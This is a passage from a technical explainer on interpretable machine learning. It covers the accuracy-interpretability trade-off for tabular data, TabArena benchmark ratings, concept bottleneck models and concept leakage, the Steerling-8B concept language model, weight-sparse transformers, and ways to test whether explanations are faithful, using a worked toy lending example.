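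The lender also needs a confidence interval. Suppose it tests both models on 4,000 applicants and they disagree on 200. The black box is right on 120 of these and the additive model on 80, so the additive model makes 40 more errors, or 10 per thousand applicants. The standard error of that difference is about √200 / 4,000, or 3.5 per thousand, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 per thousand. Testing both models on the same applicants makes the interval much narrower than testing each on a separate sample of 4,000, which would give about −8 to 28 per thousand with error rates near 20%.

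The lender can use the bootstrap to estimate a range for the difference in AUC. The lender draws 4,000 applicants at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculates the difference in AUC, and does this a thousand times. The range covers the middle 95% of the results. It accounts for luck in the choice of test applicants but not in training, so the lender should also repeat the whole comparison with several cut-off dates between training and test records.

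Finally, the lender should convert the accuracy gap into errors per thousand applicants at the threshold it uses, because AUC does not give this number. The toy lender's additive model without a pair term, fitted to repayment outcomes, is about −2.9 + 2.2D + 2.2M and has the same AUC as the black box. If the lender rejects anyone with a default probability above 50%, both models reject only the applicants with both problems, and each makes about 195 errors per thousand.

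If the lender lowers the threshold to 30%, the black box's decisions stay the same, because it gives applicants with exactly one problem a 27% probability of default. The additive model gives them 33%, so it now rejects 500 more applicants per thousand. About 135 of these people would have defaulted and 365 would have repaid, so the additive model makes 230 more errors than the black box. The example is extreme because half of all applicants share one score, but any model that ranks people well can still give poor probabilities near the threshold. The lender should count wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals separately, since they cost it different amounts.

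### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that the need to trade accuracy for interpretability is a myth for structured data, in which each feature already has a meaning, such as age or income. She repeated the argument in a conference keynote in April 2026. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), the host society's summary of the talk, she considers the trade-off unnecessary and often wrong.

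Her argument begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman that data often support several equally good explanations. Rudin calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achieved:

{ f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

L is the error, f* is the best model under consideration, and ε is the extra error that the user is willing to tolerate.

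The toy lender could measure error by log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, averaged over applicants. The black box has a log loss of 0.474, and the additive model without a pair term has 0.491. If the lender tolerates an extra 0.02, both models are in the Rashomon set and the lender can choose the readable additive model. A tolerance of only 0.01 would exclude the additive model from the set.

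A large Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model, and Rudin argues that noisy outcomes make the set large. Two borrowers with identical records may have different outcomes because one loses a job. No model can predict that from the records, which limits how much the best model can outperform the others. Noise also makes error rates harder to measure precisely, so more models look equally good. With 400 test applicants, an error rate of 20% has a standard error of 2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for an error rate of 1%.

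The last part of the argument is that practitioners respond to noise by switching to a simpler family of models, because a complex model fitted to noisy records tends to learn chance patterns that don't recur. In the simpler family, a larger proportion of the models perform almost as well as the best one.

Rudin thinks researchers missed this because they confused weak algorithms with weak types of model. Ordinary tree algorithms, for example, can miss a better tree of the same size. Her team used modern optimization to match the accuracy of black boxes with an interpretable model on a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO. In another project, to choose which New York manholes to repair, engineers could not make sense of a black box's recommendations. Accuracy improved once her team replaced it with interpretable models whose mistakes were visible.

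These examples show that the accuracy cost can be zero, but not how often it is, because they come from a team that specialises in interpretable models and chose which projects to present. In another of the team's examples, predicting breast cancer from mammograms, the simpler model performed only "nearly as well" as the black box.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) offers some broader support, citing work by Hand in which simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a large collection of datasets. Whether the lost predictive power matters depends on the decision. The paper recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each increase in complexity gains.

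The explainability axis of the trade-off is doubtful too. DARPA's chart showed explainability falling smoothly as accuracy rose. *Research paper published in IJIM*, a university announcement of a study on how users see different algorithms, describes three distinct groups instead of a continuous curve. It also warns that an algorithm can be mathematically readable without being easy for users to understand.

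### Where the argument is vulnerable

The Rashomon set depends on the best model included in the comparison. Adding a stronger black box lowers the minimum error, so simple models that were within the tolerance can drop out of the set. A finding that an additive model matched the best black box in 2019 is therefore weak evidence that one would match the best black box in 2026.

The argument from noise also applies to some tables more than others. Loan defaults and medical outcomes are noisy, but measurements from a machine may determine the outcome almost completely, in which case small differences between models are real and easy to detect. Large test samples also make small differences easier to detect. With a million test applicants instead of 400, the standard error of a 20% error rate falls from 2 percentage points to 0.04.

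The claim that complex models cope badly with noise is weaker for foundation models. It makes most sense for a model that has to learn everything from a few thousand noisy records, whereas a foundation model starts with what it learned in pretraining. A foundation model may still have trouble with noise if its pretraining data excluded noisy tables. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, trained a foundation model on artificial tables and filtered out those with too little signal. They warn that many real datasets resemble the tables they removed, so the model may perform less well on those datasets.

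Even when a simple and accurate model exists, finding it takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that methods designed to keep models small took significantly longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". The extra training time probably matters little to a lender that trains one model a year.

### Studies of interpretable models

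In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of generalized additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They used cross-validation and searched extensively over settings, for a total of 68,500 model runs, or about 245 for each model on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

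The many runs make the comparison fair to each model but don't make the 20 datasets more representative. The study dates from September 2024, before the current foundation models existed. It is good evidence that additive models can compete with the conventional methods of that time.

Billa and colleagues used many more datasets, 137 for predicting a number and 79 for predicting one of two classes. They compared 16 interpretable methods (a method used for both kinds of task counts twice), including explainable boosting machines, optimal sparse trees and symbolic regression. On the number-prediction tasks, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression usually performed best. On the two-class tasks, the methods' results overlapped heavily, their ranking was not stable, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best.

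The yes/no result fits Rudin's view that many different models perform about equally well. It also gives the lender a reason to try several interpretable models rather than only a boosting machine. But the study included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy the 16 methods gave up.

### TabArena and its Elo ratings

TabArena includes both kinds of model. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting those that were duplicates, artificial, too small or unsuited to a random split. The project has continued to add models to its public leaderboard.

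The leaderboard uses Elo, a rating system from chess. A match takes place on one dataset, and the model with the lower error wins. A model rated d points above another has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win 50% of their comparisons, and a model with a 400-point lead wins ten for every one it loses, or 91%. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1000.

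Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the June 2026 leaderboard, in which the explainable boosting machine was rated 1272, LightGBM 1433, and TabPFN-3, a foundation model, 1673. Based on these ratings, LightGBM's expected win rate against the boosting machine is about 72%, and TabPFN-3's is about 91%. Linear models were rated 962, so the boosting machine should beat them on about 86% of datasets.

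Cheng and colleagues reproduce a newer version of the ranking from October 2026, with 99 entries. Many models appear several times with different amounts of tuning. The best boosting-machine entry ranked 58th, and foundation models took the first twenty places.

| Model | Elo, June 2026 | Elo, October 2026 | Expected win rate against the EBM, October | Average error gap to the best model, October |
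|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | – | 1957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3 (foundation model) | 1673 | 1626 | 89% | 11.7% |
| LightGBM | 1433 | 1411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1272 | 1254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear models | 962 | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

Elo ratings depend on which other methods are in the comparison, as *Beyond Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so the boosting machine's lower rating in October does not mean it got worse.

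Elo also counts wins without regard to their size. A model that beat the boosting machine on ten of every eleven datasets would have the same 400-point lead whether it won by 0.001 in AUC or by 0.1. The last column of the table, which TabArena calls improvability, is more informative here. It is the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than the given model's error, averaged across datasets.

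The comparison is fair to the boosting machine. The machine's developers supplied the range of settings to try, and Erickson and colleagues note that it benefited because the one-hour time limit did not stop its training. Tuning cannot explain TabPFN-3's lead, because TabPFN-3 was not tuned. In June, it needed about 5 seconds per thousand records on a graphics processor, while the full search for the boosting machine took about 2,930 seconds on an ordinary processor.

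Several of TabArena's creators also helped develop foundation models, including an earlier version of TabPFN, so independent replication would be useful. TabArena's code and results are public, and other researchers can check them.

The boosting machine's best entry combines several machines with different settings. If it averages their probabilities instead of their log-odds, the result is no longer exactly additive and no single set of graphs describes it. The entry with a single tuned setting had a rating of 1220 and an error gap of 21.2%, so using one setting gives up little more accuracy.

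### How large the differences are

The classification results are the relevant ones for the toy lender. On TabArena's 38 classification datasets, the average gap to the best model was 22.1% for the boosting machine, 19.3% for LightGBM, 14.0% for TabPFN-3 and 4.1% for LimiX-2, the top-rated foundation model on these tasks. If those percentages held on every dataset, LightGBM's error would be about 3% lower than the boosting machine's, TabPFN-3's about 9% lower and LimiX-2's about 19% lower.

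TabArena defines error on yes/no tasks as 1 − AUC. If the boosting machine had an AUC of 0.80, these reductions would mean an AUC of about 0.807 for LightGBM, 0.819 for TabPFN-3 and 0.837 for LimiX-2. Many lenders would give up about 0.007 of AUC for readable curves, but a difference of about 0.037 could be worth a lot of money.

This conversion is only a rough guide. The averages include tasks with more than two classes, for which TabArena uses log loss. The percentage gap can also be large on datasets where every model does very well, since a rise in AUC from 0.990 to 0.992 cuts the error by 20%. On noisy credit data, much of the error is unavoidable, so the percentage gap is likely to be smaller, and with the toy lender's two features the gap is zero.

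The boosting machine falls further behind conventional black boxes when predicting a number. On the 13 datasets with this task, its average gap to the best model was 16.4%, against 10.6% for LightGBM and 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular. By the same rough conversion, LightGBM's error was 6.5% lower than the boosting machine's, and Kumo-Tabular's was 16% lower. These figures are less certain because there were so few datasets, but an insurer that predicts the size of claims should still expect to give up more accuracy than a lender that predicts defaults.

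### Harder data and new hospitals

TabArena leaves out datasets that need to be split by time or by group, although many lenders and hospitals have that kind of data. *Beyond IID* introduced a second benchmark, BeyondArena, to include such datasets. It has 142 datasets with up to a million training records each, and its first results covered three foundation models and eight other methods.

The foundation models did best on small tables and random splits, and remained competitive on data split by time with up to 100,000 training records. They lost to boosted trees and conventional neural networks on the largest tables and on grouped data, where the test cases come from groups absent from training, as when a medical model has to work at a new hospital. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, so they had no commercial reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

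In the October results from Cheng and colleagues, newer foundation models now lead BeyondArena overall, but some of their margins are smaller than on TabArena. For example, TabPFN-3 has an expected win rate against LightGBM of 62% on BeyondArena and 78% on TabArena. The overall ranking does not show whether foundation models have caught up on grouped data.

The typical difference in error is also modest. *Beyond Foundation Models* compares each method's error on BeyondArena with that of a tuned standard neural network. On the median dataset, the error was 6.0% lower for Kumo-Tabular and 1.3% lower for a version of LightGBM with extra data preparation. This suggests that the foundation model's error is typically about 5% lower than that of the boosted trees.

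Neither set of BeyondArena results includes an explainable boosting machine. On TabArena, this model was usually a little less accurate than LightGBM, so it may come close to the best model on grouped data where boosted trees beat foundation models. A hospital would have to test that itself by keeping all the patients from some hospitals out of training.

Published successes cannot replace such a test. The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists 98 published uses of the TabPFN model in healthcare and the life sciences, including early detection of pancreatic cancer and staging of liver fibrosis. The developers' list of successes shows that the model is useful in medicine, but not how often an additive model would have done as well.

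### How much of "no trade-off" survives

Kruschel and colleagues are still right that choosing an interpretable model does not always reduce accuracy. On noisy tabular data with a few meaningful features, the loss may be too small to measure. An explainable boosting machine is usually less accurate than tuned boosted trees, but on classification tasks the average difference in error is only a few percent.

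The broader claim that interpretability does not reduce accuracy on structured data no longer holds on average. The best foundation models of late 2026 beat the explainable boosting machine on nearly every TabArena dataset, and their average error is lower by roughly a sixth or more. When Rudin first made her argument, the most accurate alternatives for tabular data were mostly boosted trees and random forests, and additive models could come close to their accuracy.

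Rudin could reply that TabArena measures the accuracy given up by particular algorithms, and that a better search might find a simple model that closes the gap. Her work on trees supports this possibility, since it shows that older algorithms missed good simple models. But until someone finds such a model for a lender's data, the measured gap is the accuracy the lender would give up.

A large gap can also help the lender improve the additive model. It may mean the black box uses an interaction that the additive model lacks, as with debt and missed payments in the toy example. The lender can look for the groups of applicants where the two models' predictions differ most, add a pair term or a better feature, and repeat the comparison on fresh test records.

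## Building image and language models around named concepts

Additive models suit loan records because each column already has a meaning. Photographs and text do not come in such convenient units. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and an additive model would need a curve for each. One curve might show how the score changes with the amount of green in a pixel near the top left corner. If the camera moves slightly, that pixel shows a different part of the scene, so the curve is exact but uninformative. Pair terms would hardly help, because a bird's beak covers hundreds of pixels and can appear anywhere.

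Text has the same problem. An additive model over tokens would give "missed" the same contribution in "missed two payments" and "never missed a payment". Developers who want a readable model therefore have to first create concepts such as "red wing" or "missed payments", and then base predictions on them.

### How a concept bottleneck works

Suppose the toy lender receives scanned bank statements instead of a table. A neural network g reads each statement and produces two concept scores between 0 and 1, one for high debt (D) and one for missed payments (M). A second function f turns these scores into a prediction. The two concepts form a bottleneck because f receives no other information. If f is the formula −2 + D + M + 2DM, a loan officer can follow every step after the concept scores. The lender could also use an explainable boosting machine for f, but with either choice the officer can't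 follow how g computes the scores.

To train the model, the lender needs past statements, the outcome of each loan and the correct values of both concepts. Training then minimises two losses together:

total loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

The label loss measures errors in predicting default, the concept loss measures errors in the concept scores, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. Suppose an applicant with high debt and missed payments defaulted, and g gave these concepts scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Using log loss, the concept loss is 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62. The formula's score is 0.58, a 64% probability of default, so the label loss is 0.44. The concepts contribute more than half of the total loss when λ = 1, but only about 1% when λ = 0.01. With the smaller λ, training does little to make the second score track missed payments.

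*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks and compared three ways to train the resulting models. The independent version trains g to predict the concepts and separately trains f to predict the label from the concepts' true values. The sequential version trains g first and then trains f on g's output, so f can adapt to g's mistakes. The joint version trains both at once on the total loss, so errors in the final label can change how g computes the concepts.

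People can correct the concepts by hand in all three versions. Suppose a statement shows a missed payment that was really the bank's mistake. The officer changes M from 1 to 0, and f recalculates the score, which falls from 2 to −1. The predicted risk of default falls from 88% to 27%.

### Birds and knee X-rays

Koh and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 species each of 11,788 bird photographs showed, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the root mean square error, a measure of typical error, for the knee grades and the share of birds misidentified.

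| Model | Knee X-rays, error in grade | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Multitask network | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The multitask network predicts the concepts alongside the label but does not base the label on them, so changing a concept score does not change the prediction. It is still the right comparison for accuracy because it learns from the same concept labels as the bottleneck models. Compared with it, the bottleneck models were no less accurate on the knee task and 3.7 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on the bird task. All the models used network designs that were several years old in 2020, so the results do not show how far a bottleneck model would fall behind the best image models of 2026.

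A simple calculation in the paper suggests why the knees went so well. Suppose the concepts and the label are both noisy linear functions of d input numbers, and there are k concepts. With enough training data, the ratio of the bottleneck's avoidable error to that of a standard model is at most

((k/d)σ²_Y + σ²_C) / (σ²_Y + σ²_C)

where σ²_Y is the noise in the labels and σ²_C the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and labels ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is 0.1. A few cleanly measured concepts can thus teach a model more per example than the final label does. Real X-ray networks are not linear, but the experiment pointed the same way: the sequential bottleneck needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network.

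Correcting concepts also improved predictions. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with the radiologists' values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped with the bird images too, but those results are optimistic because they assume the person correcting the model never misidentifies an attribute.

In another test, Koh and colleagues trained the models on images with each bird species pasted onto its own type of background, then swapped the backgrounds in the test images. The error rate in identifying species was 62.7% for the standard network and 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as a red wing, so the bottleneck was trained on that attribute against many backgrounds. Its error rate is still very high, and Koh and colleagues warn that the bottleneck might not help with other concepts or other changes in the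 images.

In the knee model, f was a small three-layer network, so a radiologist could change a concept and see how the result changed, but could not read how much each concept contributed. The bird model used a single linear layer for f, which makes those contributions readable.

### When concept scores carry extra information

The scores that pass through a bottleneck are usually fractions, so they can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose the toy lender's network learns to give a debt score of 1 to renters with high debt and 0.8 to homeowners with high debt, because homeowners in the training data defaulted less often. If they have also missed payments, the formula gives these renters an 88% risk of default and the homeowners 80%. An officer who reads any score above 0.5 as "high debt" sees the same explanation for both groups, even though the model is using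 home ownership, which is not one of its named concepts.

Concept leakage occurs when a named concept also encodes information that its name doesn't describe. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, citing Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its listed contribution to the prediction would be correct, but its name would not mention gender. Leakage tends to improve accuracy, so training on the label loss encourages it.

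Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with too weak a concept loss, setting λ to 0.01 instead of 1. Replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its final predictions slightly worse, which means f had come to rely on something other than the concepts as radiologists define them.

The bird results may contain some leakage as well. The joint model passed unbounded scores to f instead of probabilities between 0 and 1. When Koh and colleagues switched to probabilities, corrections by hand worked better, but the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect the switch made training harder. Another possibility is that unbounded scores can carry more extra information, some of which the model lost in the switch.

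Accurate concept scores do not rule out the problem. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as black-winged. A network could then recognise a crow from its overall shape and output the standard list of crow attributes without using the wing. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which re-examined both tasks, notes that the knee labels, unlike the bird labels, describe individual X-rays, and warns that its results depend heavily on λ. Anyone judging a concept bottleneck therefore needs to know the value of λ and how the developers labelled the concepts.

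Prototype networks use examples instead of named concepts, so they don't need concept labels. They compare parts of a new photograph with prototypes learned from the training images, and add up the similarities to reach a prediction. They can then show the user that the bird's head in the photograph looks like the head in a prototype. The method also works on text. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 system by Ley and colleagues that builds each prediction from a small mixture of prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. As with KernelICL, the similarities are computed by a network that people can't read, so two heads that look alike to a person may match because of the lighting. A user can check for this by changing the lighting or the colour of one patch and measuring the similarity again.

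### Naming 33,000 concepts for a language model

A model for knee X-rays needs ten concepts, but a language model has to deal with almost any subject. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, or weights, in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues described it fully in August. It is a diffusion model that learns to fill in hidden tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64.

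The team built its concept library from 6.6 million documents. Software cut these into 44 million short passages, and another company's language model tagged each passage with its topics, tone and purpose, producing about 14 million different tags. The team grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones, used the language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, mostly topics, plus about 80 tones and a few dozen labels for references to demographic groups. The team then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label the training text.

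The labels are rough. A language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to passages that the labelling model had not seen, and the average rating was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5. Each label also applies to a whole passage, so it does not show which words express the concept.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the names make sense to people. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and judged 17% incoherent. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators who did not know where the names came from rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 3.50 for names other people had written. Names of related but different concepts scored 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names suit the passages, but it does not establish that they suit what Steerling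 computes, because the annotators judged words from the training text, not the model's behaviour.

### How Steerling divides a score

A language model turns the text so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers for each position (4,096 of them in Steerling). An output layer then gives every possible token a score. It multiplies the hidden state by the token's own list of weights, number by number, and adds up the results. Steerling's concept module sits just before this layer and splits the hidden state h into three parts:

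h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how active a named concept is, and Kᵢ is that concept's fixed list of 4,096 numbers. The uⱼ and Uⱼ do the same for about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops for itself. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of any token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

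W_y is the token's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the model is completing a sentence about a borrower and gives "default" a score of 2. The named concepts might contribute 1.2 (0.7 from "missed payments" and 0.5 from "high debt"), the unnamed concepts 0.5, and the residual 0.3. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position, so a reader can inspect them all.

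The sum is exact for any set of concepts, because the module calculates the residual by subtracting the concepts from the hidden state. If the named concepts contributed a meaningless −5 in the example, the residual would become 6.5 and the total would still be 2. The developers therefore have to train the model to use the concepts, which they do with four losses.

The first is the usual language-model loss for predicting hidden tokens. The second trains the named concepts to match the passage labels. Since a label does not say which token expresses the concept, the model combines its estimates into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

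1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

With estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for three tokens, the result is 0.93. One clear mention is enough to satisfy the label.

The third loss keeps the residual small by training the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the correct named concepts would leave unexplained. The fourth loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. Without it, both parts could carry the same information, and the split between them would be arbitrary, as it is for two correlated features in an additive model.

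To limit leakage during training, the developers often replaced the model's concept scores with the labelled values before they reached the output layer. They tested this in small models, using a language model to rate how well each concept's most strongly promoted tokens matched its name. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 when they made the replacement at least half the time, and 2.6 when they phased it out. In Steerling, they phased it out over the last 150 billion tokens of training, because no labels are available when people use the model. The rating stayed at about 3.8. But the rating covers only the tokens that a concept promotes, so it would not detect extra information in the concept's activity.

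### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions, and for 89.3% after further training to follow instructions. Both figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they are upper limits on the named share. In the example above, the combined share is 85%, but the named share is 60%. Guide Labs has published a notebook that splits each token's score into the three parts, so users can measure the named share on their own text.

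The unnamed concepts are harder to interpret. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets each one after training by finding the tokens it promotes most. This is a post-hoc explanation inside a model that is otherwise interpretable by design. A list of promoted tokens also may not show what activates the concept.

The developers' calculation of the share also favours the concepts. They add the absolute sizes of the three contributions, so large contributions that cancel out still count. If the named concepts contributed 5, the unnamed ones −5 and the residual 2, the concept share would be 83%, although the residual would account for the entire score. The developers also calculate the share for one token's score at a time. A concept that adds 3 points to every token's score therefore counts as a large contribution, although it does not change any probability,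 because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs' model announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the named and unnamed concepts together provide most of the information needed for those benchmarks, but again it does not show how much each kind contributes.

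The residual mattered more during training. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design that had no residual and forced everything through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, the model without a residual levelled off at 31% and the one with it at 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so the difference is substantial. The team kept the residual and accepted that part of each prediction would have no explanation.

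Steering offers another kind of evidence, since strengthening a concept that affects the output should make the model write about that subject. At first this worked only partly, and roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. They then trained the model specifically to respond to steering, and the average rating for how strongly the text expressed the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. This training makes steering more useful but less informative as a test, because a model trained to write about a subject on command may still ignore that concept in ordinary predictions.

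This evaluation comes entirely from the company that built Steerling and offers it as a product. The weights and code are public, so outside researchers can repeat the tests.

### What the concepts cost in accuracy

Madsen and colleagues measured the small penalty, which they reported as constant, by comparing language models that differed only in whether they had the concept module. They made this comparison for diffusion models and for ordinary models that predict the next token, using four computing budgets for each kind and several model sizes for each budget.

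The penalty varies slightly with the computing budget because the fitted curves have different exponents. For next-token models, the lowest loss at computing budget C is proportional to C^−0.060 without the module and C^−0.070 with it. For diffusion models, the exponents are −0.053 and −0.072. Taken literally, these fits imply that the models with concepts improve slightly faster, with their loss falling by an extra 7% for next-token models and 12% for diffusion models over a thousandfold increase in computing.

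Madsen and colleagues think these slopes make the module look better than it is, because the concept library is the same size for every model and so handicaps the smallest ones most. The module accounts for about 89% of all parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling, so the handicap shrinks as models grow. The runs are good evidence that the penalty does not increase over the tested range, but weaker evidence about models far larger than Steerling. Steerling's loss was 2.72, higher than the 2.61 extrapolated from the smaller runs.

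The benchmark results are less favourable than "within about 10%" suggests. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 57.8% for six open models trained with more computation. It beat the two weakest, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B, while the strongest, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%. Among instruction-trained models the gap was wider, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five competitors averaging 45.4%. None of these competitors is newer than early 2025.

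Much of this gap probably comes from training problems unrelated to concepts. Madsen and colleagues found that they had hidden too many tokens late in training, which damaged the model's general knowledge, and had included too little mathematics and code in the training text. They corrected both problems in the last stage. A company choosing a model for its accuracy should still go by the benchmark results, because it would have to use the model as it is.

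### Networks with mostly zero weights

Steerling's concepts are named in advance, but an ordinary network computes them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead made the computation itself easier to follow and looked for names afterwards.

The models are transformers, the standard design for language models, trained on Python code. After every training step, the algorithm sets all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 stays nonzero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

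Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found the part of a network that performs a task by removing as many units as possible while keeping performance above a set level. They fixed each removed unit at its average value. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits left in their networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

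In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections, and a programmer could check the explanation of how it works step by step. An early layer computes one signal that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

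A second circuit shows why such detail is useful. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A long list dilutes this average. Two brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the full model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. This successful prediction makes the explanation much more convincing than if it only fitted behaviour the researchers had already seen.

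Gao and colleagues at OpenAI spent about a day explaining each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Sparser networks are also less capable at a given size. Making a network larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both capability and readability, but takes a lot of computation. The team describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Steerling has about a hundred times that many parameters, or more. They also report early results from training a sparse model to stand in for an existing ordinary one, which would make the technique a post-hoc explainer.

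A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), studies whether people can understand single weights. It tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and a small ordinary language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in the ordinary models. Explaining single weights helps because a circuit describes only one task, and the same weight can do different things in different circuits. But the models are small, and understanding many separate weights may not be enough to understand how they work together.

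### Testing the sum and the concepts

A concept model needs one test of whether each concept contributes the stated amount to the prediction, and another of whether the concept means what its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues call the first property causal faithfulness and the second semantic faithfulness. They do not claim that people can understand the whole of Steerling.

If the model's last step is a sum, the lender can test the first claim by setting one concept to zero just before that step, holding everything else fixed, and checking that the score changes by the listed contribution. Any difference beyond rounding means that the software is reporting something other than the model's computation. The lender can then remove the residual, followed by the unnamed concepts as well, and measure accuracy each time. If accuracy falls sharply when only the named concepts remain, a list of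 them is a poor explanation of the predictions. For a language model, the lender should also compare a concept's contributions to two competing words, such as "default" and "repay", so that anything it adds to both cancels out.

The second claim depends on the unreadable network that computes the concepts, so the lender can only test it by experiment. The lender should have people label a fresh sample, rather than use the system that labelled the training data, and calculate the error for each concept separately, because the average can be good even when the model detects a few concepts badly. Guide Labs reports an AUC of 0.962 for detecting named concepts, but the reference labels in its training data were automatic, and a high score against such labels could mean that the model has copied the labelling system's mistakes.

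The lender can learn more by changing the input. It can delete the missed payments from a scanned statement and run the network again. The score for missed payments should fall, and the score for high debt should hardly move. If the missed-payments score also changes when the lender alters only the bank's logo, the network has learned to base that score partly on the logo.

The lender can check for leakage by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 and seeing whether accuracy drops. A drop suggests leakage but doesn't prove it, because a score of 0.6 may reflect real uncertainty from a blurred scan. A better test is to take applicants whose true concept values are identical and train a small model to predict something else about them, such as home ownership or gender, from their concept scores. In the toy example, this model could identify every homeowner from the debt scores of 0.8 and 1.

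## Training an explainer together with the predictor

The two-part loss that trains a concept bottleneck also works for other kinds of explanation:

total loss = prediction loss + weight × explanation loss

The explanation loss measures a fault in the explanations, such as highlighting too many words or differing from a reason that a person wrote. Developers set the weight on this loss before training, which determines how much the prediction loss can rise in exchange for a given fall in the explanation loss. Suppose a change to the network would raise the prediction loss by 0.02 and lower the explanation loss by 0.1. With a weight of 0.1, the change would raise the total loss by 0.01, so training would not make it. With a weight of 1, the change would lower the total loss by 0.08, so training would make it.

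The losses for accuracy and explanation may be on different scales, so a weight of 1 does not mean that they count equally. If a network writes its explanation as a sentence, the explanation loss adds up the errors on every word and can be much larger than the loss for a single label. Developers therefore have to try several weights on validation data, and a good weight for one method is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

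### Selecting the words that a predictor may use

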